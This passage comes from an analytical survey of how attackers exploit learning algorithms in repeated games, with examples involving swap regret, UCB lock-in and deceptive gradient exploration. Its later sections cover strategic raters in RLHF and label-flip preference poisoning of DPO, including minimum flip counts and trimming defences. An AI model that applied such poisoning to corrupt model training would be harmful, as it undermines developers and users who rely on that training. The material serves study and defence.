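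The attacker averages 0.9 per round. In the last 450 rounds, the learner's best response is Middle, but Middle's total is still so low from the first half that the learner doesn't switch to it before the game ends.

Low regret does not protect the learner here. It earns 50 in the first 500 rounds, loses 50 in the next 50 and gets nothing afterwards. Its total is 0, and no single action would have earned it more, so its regret is zero.

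Deng and colleagues prove a similar result for every *mean-based* learner, one that rarely plays an action whose total reward is well behind another's. Common versions of Exp3 and Hedge are mean-based. They shift their probabilities gradually, but an opponent can still exploit them with the same two-phase plan.

### Why low swap regret stops this

Ordinary regret compares the learner's payoff with the payoff from playing the best single action throughout. *Swap regret* compares it with the payoff from the best set of consistent replacements, such as "whenever you played Right, play Middle instead". In the example, that replacement would have earned the learner 450, so the learner's swap regret is 450 although its ordinary regret is 0.

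Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains why a learner with low swap regret escapes the trap. The learner keeps a separate tally for each action, covering only the rounds in which it played that action. When it switches to Right, it starts a new tally in which Middle gains 1 per round and Right gains nothing, so it soon moves to Middle and the attacker starts losing 2 per round. Blum and Mansour (2005) showed how to turn any no-regret rule into one with low swap regret.

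The general proof that low swap regret limits the attacker to V is short:

1. Sort the rounds by the action b that the learner played, and work out the attacker's average mixture in each group.
2. If the learner's swap regret is close to zero, b must be close to a best response to that mixture. Otherwise, replacing b in those rounds would have gained a lot.
3. By the definition of V, a mixture to which b is a best response earns the attacker at most V against b.
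4. The attacker therefore earns little more than V in each group, and so overall.

More precisely, if the learner's average swap regret per round is r, the attacker averages at most V + Cr, where C depends on the game and can be large. In one of Hartline's examples, the attacker earns 1 if it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and otherwise nothing. The learner earns a small amount, say 0.01, if it plays Right against Up, and otherwise nothing. Here V is 0 and C is 100, so an average swap regret of 0.005 still lets the attacker average up to 0.5 per round. If total swap regret grows as √T, reaching that average takes about 40,000 rounds, ignoring constants, during which the learner loses at most 0.01 per round.

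*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learning rule without low swap regret, there is a game in which an attacker can earn more than its Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. Hartline notes that in Bayesian games, where players have private types, the learner needs a stronger condition than low swap regret.

A learner with only two actions doesn't need a special rule to avoid this kind of exploitation. The only possible replacements are A with B, B with A, or both. Each single replacement amounts to always playing one action, which ordinary regret already covers, and the gain from both is the sum of the separate gains. Low regret therefore implies low swap regret. A shop that uses Exp3 to choose between two products is safe, but it may not be once it adds a third.

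### Locking in a UCB learner

These results cover learners whose regret stays low whatever the opponent does. UCB has no such guarantee, because it assumes each action's rewards come from a fixed distribution. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) studies an attacker that exploits this assumption in two phases. In the first, generous phase, the attacker plays so that one action, the target, gives the learner high rewards. It then switches to a selfish strategy under which the target is good for the attacker but no longer the learner's best action. The learner keeps choosing the target until the target's average reward has fallen far enough that UCB selects another action.

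In their constructed test game, the attacker can play Generous or Selfish, and the learner can choose the target action or the other one. The attacker's payoff again comes first.

| | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Selfish** | 1, 0.45 | 0, 0.55 |

The learner tries each action once while the attacker is generous, then chooses the target 1,000 more times. At that point it has 1,001 observations of the target, all equal to 1, and one observation of the other action, equal to 0. The attacker switches to Selfish. With Kocabay and colleagues' exploration setting of 0.2, the learner still prefers the target after q selfish rounds if

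(1001 + 0.45q)/(1001 + q) + 0.2√(ln(1003 + q)/(1001 + q)) > 0.2√(ln(1003 + q)).

At the switch, the target action's average plus its bonus is 1.02. The other action's average is 0, so its total is just its bonus, 0.53. The two totals meet at about 0.58 after 3,525 rounds, and only then does the learner try the other action. In each of those rounds, it earned 0.45 instead of 0.55.

Kocabay and colleagues prove that a deceptive attacker earns more than the Stackelberg value if its extra payoff per locked-in round multiplied by the number of those rounds exceeds its greatest possible loss per round before the switch multiplied by the number of rounds before it. They don't claim that every game meets this condition. Their simulations compare the deceptive attacker with one that plays its Stackelberg strategy throughout.

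| Test | Rounds | Deceptive attacker's gain or loss against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random games with ten actions each | 20,000 | −7,789 |
| Security games | 20,000 | +10 |
| Constructed game, UCB learner | 200,000 | +55,179 |
| Constructed game, UCB learner that tests for change | 200,000 | −527 |
| Constructed game, Exp3 learner | 200,000 | +82,765 |

The last figure is an average of five runs that varied widely. In all three tests on the constructed game, the attacker went back to its Stackelberg strategy once the learner tried the other action. When the attacker stayed selfish against the ordinary UCB learner, it finished 90,059 behind the baseline.

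The gain of 55,179 is weaker evidence for the attack than it appears, because the baseline was weak. In this game, the attacker's Stackelberg strategy is to play Selfish 10/11 of the time, which would earn it 181,818 over 200,000 rounds if the learner always chose the target. But at exactly that mixture, both actions are worth 0.5 to the learner. It chose the target only about half the time, and the baseline attacker earned 95,009.

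The deceptive attacker earned 150,188, but only about 3,500 of that came from the locked-in rounds. Almost all the rest came after it had returned to the Stackelberg strategy. The learner then chose the target more than 80% of the time, probably because the generous phase had left the target with a higher average, which broke the tie in the attacker's favour. The attacker could break the tie more simply by playing Selfish 90% of the time. The target is then worth 0.505 to the learner and the other action 0.495, and the attacker can earn up to 180,000, less whatever it loses while the learner explores. That is more than deception earned against either UCB or Exp3.

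The game doesn't meet the paper's condition for a profit either. Compared with the Stackelberg value, the attacker gains about 320 in the locked-in rounds but loses about 911 in the rounds before the switch. The experiment confirms that UCB reacts slowly to a change in the attacker's play, but it doesn't show that an attacker can use this delay to beat the best commitment.

The test for change is a simple defence against a sudden switch. A learner that discarded its history when the target's reward fell left the trap after three rounds instead of about 3,500. An attacker could try to avoid detection by lowering the reward in smaller steps, but would gain less from each step.

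### Copying the learner's exploration

Many learners choose a quantity, such as a price or an amount of a resource, instead of picking from a list. If they don't know how their costs depend on that quantity, they can vary it slightly at random and see whether the cost goes up or down. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) shows how an attacker with some information about these variations can exploit them.

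In each round, the learner adds a small random step δμ to its current choice x₁, where μ is a random direction and δ is the step size. It observes its cost J₁ and estimates the gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase in its cost) as (n/δ) × J₁ × μ, where n is the number of quantities it controls. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average is nearly right as long as the other player's moves are unrelated to μ.

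The attacker breaks that condition. It receives a signal Θ that is correlated with μ, and adds cδΘ to its own move, where c is a number it chooses. The learner's cost now changes partly because of its own step and partly because of the attacker's matching step, and the learner attributes the whole change to itself. Its average estimate becomes

∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁,

plus an error that shrinks with δ. ∇₁J₁ is the true gradient, ∇₂J₁ is the effect of the attacker's choice on the learner's cost, and the matrix Γ measures how strongly the signal follows μ. The second term doesn't shrink when the learner takes smaller steps.

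At an ordinary Nash equilibrium away from the limits of what the players may choose, ∇₁J₁ = 0 and ∇₂J₂ = 0, where J₂ is the attacker's cost. At the *deceptive Nash equilibrium*, the conditions are instead

∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁ = 0 and ∇₂J₂ = 0.

If the solution lies on a boundary, a corresponding inequality replaces the equations. The attacker still minimises its true cost, given what the learner does, but the learner minimises the wrong cost.

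In the paper's example, two players share two resources. On the first resource, the learner's cost near the equilibrium is x₁² + x₁x₂ − 4x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the learner and the attacker use and x₁x₂ represents congestion. Without deception, the learner settles where 2x₁ + x₂ = 4. The attacker picks up a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and uses c = 0.8, so cΓ = 0.6, and the learner instead settles where 2.6x₁ + x₂ = 4. The attacker tends to use more whenever the learner tries using more, so the learner overestimates the cost of increasing its use.

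The deception lowers the attacker's long-run cost over both resources by about 1.15 and raises the learner's by about 0.8. The learner's use of the first resource falls from 0.67 to 0.48, while the attacker's rises from 2.67 to 2.76.

Tang and colleagues prove that play approaches this shifted equilibrium if the game is *strongly monotone*, a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium, and if c isn't large enough to destroy that property. With suitably decreasing learning steps, the average squared distance from the deceptive equilibrium after k rounds is at most

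M/(δ²k) + Rδ²,

where M and R are constants. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows at the same rate as without deception, so slow or erratic convergence won't necessarily warn the learner that something is wrong.

The proposed remedy is to remove the correlation. In *masking*, the learner privately reverses its random step with probability 1/2 after the attacker has received its signal, so the signal no longer carries any information about the direction taken. The learner can also draw a new step at that point, or delay the attacker's information by a round. In simulations, each measure brought play back close to the ordinary equilibrium.

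Masking works only if the leak comes before the reversal. Tang and colleagues' model also allows an attacker who measures the learner's actual move while choosing its own. Masking the earlier plan would not help against such an attacker, so the learner would have to hide its move or make both players move at the same time.

In an earlier paper, *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, Tang, Javed and colleagues (2025) studied learners that explore with regular waves instead of random steps. An attacker who knows the wave's frequency can reproduce it, so Tang and colleagues compare the exploration signal to a private key in cryptography. The newer result is more worrying for learners because the attacker needs only a noisy, occasional hint of the random step.

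### How hard is it to plan the best exploitation?

The attacker in the three-action game needed to switch only once, but the best plan may be much more complicated. Deng and colleagues describe the problem as steering. A mean-based learner's next move depends only on its running total for each action, so the attacker can plan a route through the possible totals and collect payoffs along the way.

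*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) proves that in general-sum games, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find the attacker a plan within a certain fixed loss per round of the best one. The result covers a wide class of mean-based learners and holds even if the attacker may randomise.

Overman (August 2026) found in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* that the difficulty remains in games close to zero-sum. In a rank-one game, the sum of the two players' payoffs in each cell equals a number for the row times a number for the column. Efficient methods can find a Nash equilibrium of such a game, but approximating the value of the attacker's best plan against a continuous-time version of Hedge is NP-hard, even if the attacker has to use the same mixture throughout.

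Overman also gives a small game in which switching helps. The attacker earns 1 when it plays the second row and the learner plays the second column. It can first play the other row, which earns it nothing but teaches the learner to prefer the second column. At one learning speed, the attacker does best to spend the first 20% of the time on that row, and averages 0.55 instead of the 0.50 it would get from any constant strategy. Its Stackelberg value is 1, however, so it still earns far less from this slow learner than it would from one that responded immediately.

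These hardness results describe the worst cases as games grow. In a game with a handful of actions, a simple plan may still be good enough to exploit the learner.

An attacker who doesn't know the learner's payoffs must first discover how the learner responds. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which this takes exponentially many rounds against a certain mean-based learner. To observe the learner's response to one action, the attacker must play that action until it outweighs the rest of the learner's history, so each observation takes several times as long as the one before. Against a learner with low swap regret, the attacker can find its Stackelberg strategy efficiently in the same games. Low swap regret thus limits what the attacker can gain, but may also help it reach that limit sooner.

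### Does noise protect the learner?

In zero-sum games, an attacker can't beat the value of the game by a fixed amount per round against a no-regret learner, but it can still make a smaller profit. For example, penalty kicks are a form of matching pennies in which the kicker wins if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way. The goalkeeper might use Hedge with step size η while the kicker alternates between left and right.

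Before each left kick, the goalkeeper's record is balanced, so he is equally likely to dive either way and the kicker breaks even on average. After the left kick, he is slightly more likely to dive left, so the kicker kicks right and earns about η on average. With η = 0.001, a typical setting for a million kicks, the kicker's total profit is about 500.

This plan relies on knowing how the goalkeeper will react, so noise in his records might be expected to stop it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, a second paper from October 2026, find that it generally doesn't. They study a family of learners that includes Hedge and distinguish three ways to earn more than the value of the game:

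- The attacker can play one fixed strategy and profit while the learner is still giving up its poor responses. Under their conditions on the noise and the learning rate, the total profit stays below a constant however long the game lasts.
- When several responses are equally good, the attacker can exploit the average mixture the learner settles on, if that mixture is itself open to exploitation.
- The attacker can alternate, as the kicker does, and profit from the learner's movements.

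When the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/√t, an opponent can earn a profit of order √T, with or without noise, by exploiting the mixture the learner settles on. The opponent can also earn a profit of this order by alternating, if the game and the noise meet further conditions.

Noise can reduce the profit from alternating. Suppose the goalkeeper's learning rate falls more slowly, in proportion to t^(−1/4). Without noise, alternating earns the kicker a profit of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million kicks, ignoring constants. If the goalkeeper's errors add up over time, it earns only about √T, or 1,000. The errors eventually make him dive almost always to one side, and one more kick hardly affects where he dives. The kicker can't exploit this directly, because she doesn't see the errors and doesn't know which side he favours.

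### The learning rule as a commitment

A designer normally chooses the learning rule before play begins, and an attacker may find out what it is. The choice is therefore a commitment, even if the learner adapts in every later round. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule by its *menu*, the set of long-run averages of play that an opponent can bring about. In the three-action game, the menu of a rule that follows the highest total includes 50% Top with Left, 5% Bottom with Left, and 45% Bottom with Right, but the menu of a rule with low swap regret does not include this average.

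A learner is *non-manipulable* if the attacker, whatever its payoffs, can do no better in the long run than play the same mixed strategy in every round. When there is only one learner, a no-regret rule has this property exactly when its swap regret is low. A designer can therefore choose a non-manipulable rule without knowing the attacker's payoffs.

When there are several learners, low swap regret for each one isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose several sellers use pricing software on the same marketplace, and its owner tries to steer them. If the sellers don't share a source of randomness, the owner may be able to manipulate them as a group. Collina and colleagues construct rules that prevent this when all the sellers adopt them. The rules compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in every round, and they prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient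 alternative exists in general.

Spending limits also weaken the guarantee that comes with low swap regret. When a learner has a budget, as in ad auctions, low swap regret no longer provides both good learning and protection from manipulation (*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, 2026).

Low swap regret may not be the learner's best commitment, even where it prevents manipulation. In the report game, a learner with low swap regret ends up trusting the seller and earns 0.55 per round, like any other no-regret learner. The seller earns its Stackelberg value of 0.6 per report it writes.

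Acting on only 79% of "good" reports earns the learner about 0.70 and limits the seller to about 0.40, but this isn't a no-regret rule. Once the seller is honest, the learner has regret of about 0.05 per round for as long as it keeps its commitment. The designer also has to know roughly what a false report costs the seller, which isn't necessary for a learner with low swap regret.

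## What changes when the rewards are human judgements?

Companies train language models on rewards from human raters, who mostly pick the better of two answers to the same prompt instead of giving scores.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns these choices into rewards in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to the raters' choices. They usually assume that a rater picks the first answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the other answer's. If d is 1, the rater picks the first answer 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model's probabilities to the choices. It replaces d with β × ln(x), where x is the factor by which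 training has multiplied the odds of the first answer against the second, and developers choose β. With either method, anyone who supplies comparisons is supplying rewards and can falsify them.

### Strategic and malicious raters

A malicious rater wants the model to fail or to adopt some harmful target policy, whereas a strategic rater misreports to get a model that suits their own taste. For example, someone who slightly prefers short answers might reject every long one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two because a designer can try to remove a strategic rater's reason to lie. A training method is *strategyproof* if honesty is a best response for every rater, whatever the others report.

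Suppose three raters want a chatbot's formality, on a scale from 0 to 10, to be as close as possible to their ideals of 3, 4 and 5. If the developer sets the formality to the mean of their reports and all three report honestly, it will be 4. The third rater can report 8 instead, which raises the mean to 5. The first rater can then report 0 and bring the mean back to 4.

With the median, the honest result is also 4, but the third rater gains nothing by reporting 8, because the middle report is still 4. They can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which lowers it. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a median rule is strategyproof when the options lie on one line and each person prefers outcomes nearer their ideal. If a malicious rater replaced the third, the median would stay between 3 and 4, while the mean could be anything from 2.33 to 5.67.

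Raters who only make comparisons can still exaggerate their preferences by choosing their favourite too consistently. Under the usual assumption, a rater with a mild preference (d = 0.4) picks the favoured answer 60% of the time. One who picks it 95% of the time appears to have a d of 2.9. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on the raters as one that answers each query by copying a randomly chosen rater. If two raters mildly prefer opposite answers, the model gives each answer half the time. If one of them starts picking their favourite every time, the model gives that answer 70% of the time.

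### How far can one rater pull the result?

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods reward this kind of lie. In a version of their example, one rater values only detail and another values only humour. Style A has half a unit of each, while style B has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no humour. The developer picks the style with the higher total.

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
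| First rater's true value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true value | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1.00** | **0.75** |
| First rater's value when pretending to dislike humour | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after the lie** | **0.50** | **0.75** |

By lying, the first rater gets style B and raises their own payoff from 0.50 to 0.75.

A maximin rule, which picks the style that is best for the worst-off rater, doesn't prevent this. Suppose each unit of detail or humour is worth half a point to the second rater, who therefore gets 0.50 from A and 0.375 from B. If both raters are honest, the rule picks A. If the first rater again pretends to dislike humour, they appear to get nothing from A, so the rule picks B.

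One liar among many can do much more damage. Suppose ten raters value detail at 1 per unit, an eleventh values humour at 1 per unit, and the method accepts reported values of up to 10. Style A has 0.99 units of detail. Style B has 0.01 units of humour and one unit of exclamation marks, which nobody values. The eleventh rater claims to value exclamation marks at 10, so B's reported total is 10 against 9.9 for A, and the method picks B. The true total falls from 9.9 to 0.01, all of which goes to the liar. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the value of a method that maximises the raters' total reward, even with unlimited data.

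The developer could stop this particular lie by requiring every rater's values to have the same overall size. But Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, find that honesty is rarely best even when all groups' reported rewards have the same maximum or the same sum. A group that likes some answers more than others can always gain by understating its reward for its least favourite answer, if that reward is above zero.

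### Charging for influence

Sun and colleagues propose charging each group for the loss that its report causes the others. In the table, the developer would choose style A if the first rater didn't take part, and the second rater would get 0.50. An honest report from the first rater causes the second no loss, so the first rater pays nothing and keeps 0.50. If the first rater lies, they get 0.75 but pay 0.50 for the second rater's loss, which leaves them with 0.25.

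With these payments, honesty is a best response whatever the other groups report. But to calculate the payments, the developer must know what the model would have been without each group, which takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can produce negative payments.

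They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, a language model from Meta, using one group that valued harmlessness and another that valued humour. The developer chose among blends of models trained for each group. Without payments, a group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much it disagreed with the other group. With payments, each group did best by being honest in every case they tested. But a malicious group may decide that the damage is worth the payment, and most raters expect companies to pay them.

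### What does honesty cost?

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments or further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case.

Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. If a voting rule is strategyproof and can produce three or more outcomes, it always follows the same voter, called a dictator. A strategyproof rule that uses chance can only choose at random among dictatorships and rules that only ever pick from a fixed pair of options. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but a dictator picks their own favourite, which is worth only about 1. If there are many options, a rule confined to a fixed pair will usually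 miss the compromise.

The theorem's reference to pairs also suggests a way around it. Majority voting is strategyproof when there are only two options. Wojtowicz and colleagues model each of a language model's many queries as a choice between two answers and assume that a rater's rewards add up across queries. They prove that holding a separate vote on each query is strategyproof, and so is letting a randomly drawn rater decide.

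These rules ignore how strongly people feel. If 99 raters prefer one answer by 0.01 and one rater prefers the other by 100, a majority vote gives up 100 points to gain about 1. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a random dictator can do arbitrarily badly. Their four data sets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, contained no such extreme conflicts, and the loss was limited.

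Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method extends the median to many features:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much they value each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median rater's value for each feature separately.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all medians that the margins allow.

They assume that the model can vary each feature without affecting the others. Under that assumption, a rater who wants more humour can't get it by lying, for the same reason as in the formality example. Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, of order √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons per rater, if the comparisons cover every policy the model might adopt.

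If we ignore similar coverage factors, their bound on the lost reward is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). For 10 features and 100 raters, the first term is about 0.32. Reducing the second term to the same size requires a million comparisons from each rater, so the bound is of little practical use at that scale.

The first term also relies on a lemma that the median approaches the mean as the number of raters grows, which isn't true in general. Suppose 60% of raters value humour at −1 and 40% value it at +2. The mean is +0.2, but the median is −1 however many raters there are, so the method removes humour that would raise the total reward. The bound holds only if raters' values are spread roughly evenly around the mean.

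### How few flipped labels are enough?

A malicious rater, or an outsider with access to the stored data, can reverse some of the choices. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) studies this attack on DPO, using a simplified model in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, reversing a given choice shifts the training signal by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far.

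Let G measure how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the attacker's target policy. Flipping one label can offset at most 2β of this pull, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. If G is 100 and β is 1, the minimum is 50. The attacker may need more, because the flips also have to push in the right direction, and no number of flips can reach some targets.

The experiments used the Stanford Human Preferences data set. In one test, the researchers picked 7 comparisons and defined the target as the policy that flipping them would produce. An attack with 7 flips among 50 comparisons then moved the trained policy 0.224 away from the clean one and to within 0.012 of the target. This shows that an attacker can find a small set of effective flips when one exists, but not that 7 flips can install any behaviour.

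In the bandit attacks, the attacker had to falsify a shrinking share of rewards as the learner settled on the target action. With a fixed data set, the share that must be flipped stays about the same as the data set grows, because the pull G adds up over all the comparisons. Ten times as much data of the same kind raises the minimum number of flips about tenfold.

### Removing the most influential comparisons

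The same three researchers propose a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). The attacker may flip any K of N labels. The defender knows an upper limit on K but not which labels were flipped, and has no clean data to compare them with.

The size of a flip's effect depends only on how much the two answers differ, not on which one the label favours, so the defender can score every comparison before training, even if some labels are false. *Trim-K* deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. *Soft-Trim-K* keeps every comparison but gives the highest-scoring ones very little weight.

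Let S be the sum of the K highest scores and s the next highest score. Trim-K's training signal then differs from that of clean DPO by at most

(S + Ks)/N + Ks/(N − K).

The first term accounts for honest data that the defence may discard, and the second accounts for flipped comparisons among those that remain. Under further assumptions, this also limits how far the final policy can move.

But K flips can shift ordinary DPO's training signal by at most S/N, which is never more than the bound for Trim-K. For example, if N is 1,000, K is 100, S is 180 and s is 1, the limits are 0.18 without the defence and 0.39 with it. The actual error from discarding data may be much smaller than its bound, but the evidence that trimming helps comes from the experiments, not the formula.

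Yang and colleagues trained simple models on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford data with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each policy diverged from one trained on clean labels, where zero means no difference.

| Attack | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the highest-scoring comparisons | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Aims for a target policy (all methods with an added penalty) | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

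The added penalty discourages large changes to the model's parameters. The first attack is the best case for Trim-K, because it flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes. Against the targeted attack, which is closer to what a real attacker would want, trimming lowered the divergence by only 9%.

The guarantee fails if defenders set K too low, but if they set it too high, they lose more honest data, including the comparisons between the most different answers. In tests on three data sets, the defence could do more harm than the attack when there were few flips. The guarantees don't cover full language models, whose features change during training.

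### Comparisons, disagreement and missing truth

Corruption budgets carry over to comparisons fairly directly. In a *duelling bandit*, the learner picks two actions and sees only which one wins. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) bounds regret when the total corruption of these results is at most C. Comparisons also limit the size of each lie, because a rater can only reverse a choice. Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, by contrast, could use one enormous false reward.

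The duelling result assumes that one action beats every other in a majority of comparisons. With many raters there may be no such action, even if all of them are honest. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of rewards can match the majority's choices. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the result of RLHF then depends on which pairs the data set contains. If it contains only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the fitted rewards put A first. If it contains only comparisons of B with C and C with A, they put B first. Someone who selects the pairs can therefore determine which answer comes first without falsifying any labels.

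Disagreement also weakens defences that combine several sources. A majority vote relies on honest sources agreeing. When the reports are about taste, an outlier may come from an honest person with unusual preferences, so a method that discards outliers will ignore minority preferences.

The true reward is the hardest part to replace. Rangi and colleagues' learner could choose to check a reward, and Nika and colleagues' learner saw its true score after every round. Human feedback can be checked in a similar way when it concerns facts. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), drivers report the probability that a road is congested, and road sensors later show whether it was. The platform multiplies each driver's weight by 1 − α(report − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for congestion and 0 otherwise, and α is a small step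 size. A driver who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.40 if they report 1, so honest reporting gives them the highest expected weight.

The platform's regret against the most accurate driver grows only with √T over T rounds. Taking the median of the reports can leave regret proportional to T, because the median may differ from the reports of a driver who is always right. Another common method infers the truth from the reports and gives more weight to drivers who agree with the inferred truth. Its regret can also be proportional to T, because drivers can gain weight by siding with the majority.

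Nobody can later observe whether a joke was funny or an answer was too formal. *Users as Annotators* (2025) offers a partial substitute for such observations. Its method shows users answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and treats users as more reliable if they tend to prefer the better model's answers. This can identify careless users, but a strategic user could choose the better answer whenever the difference in quality is obvious and lie only about the topics they want to influence.
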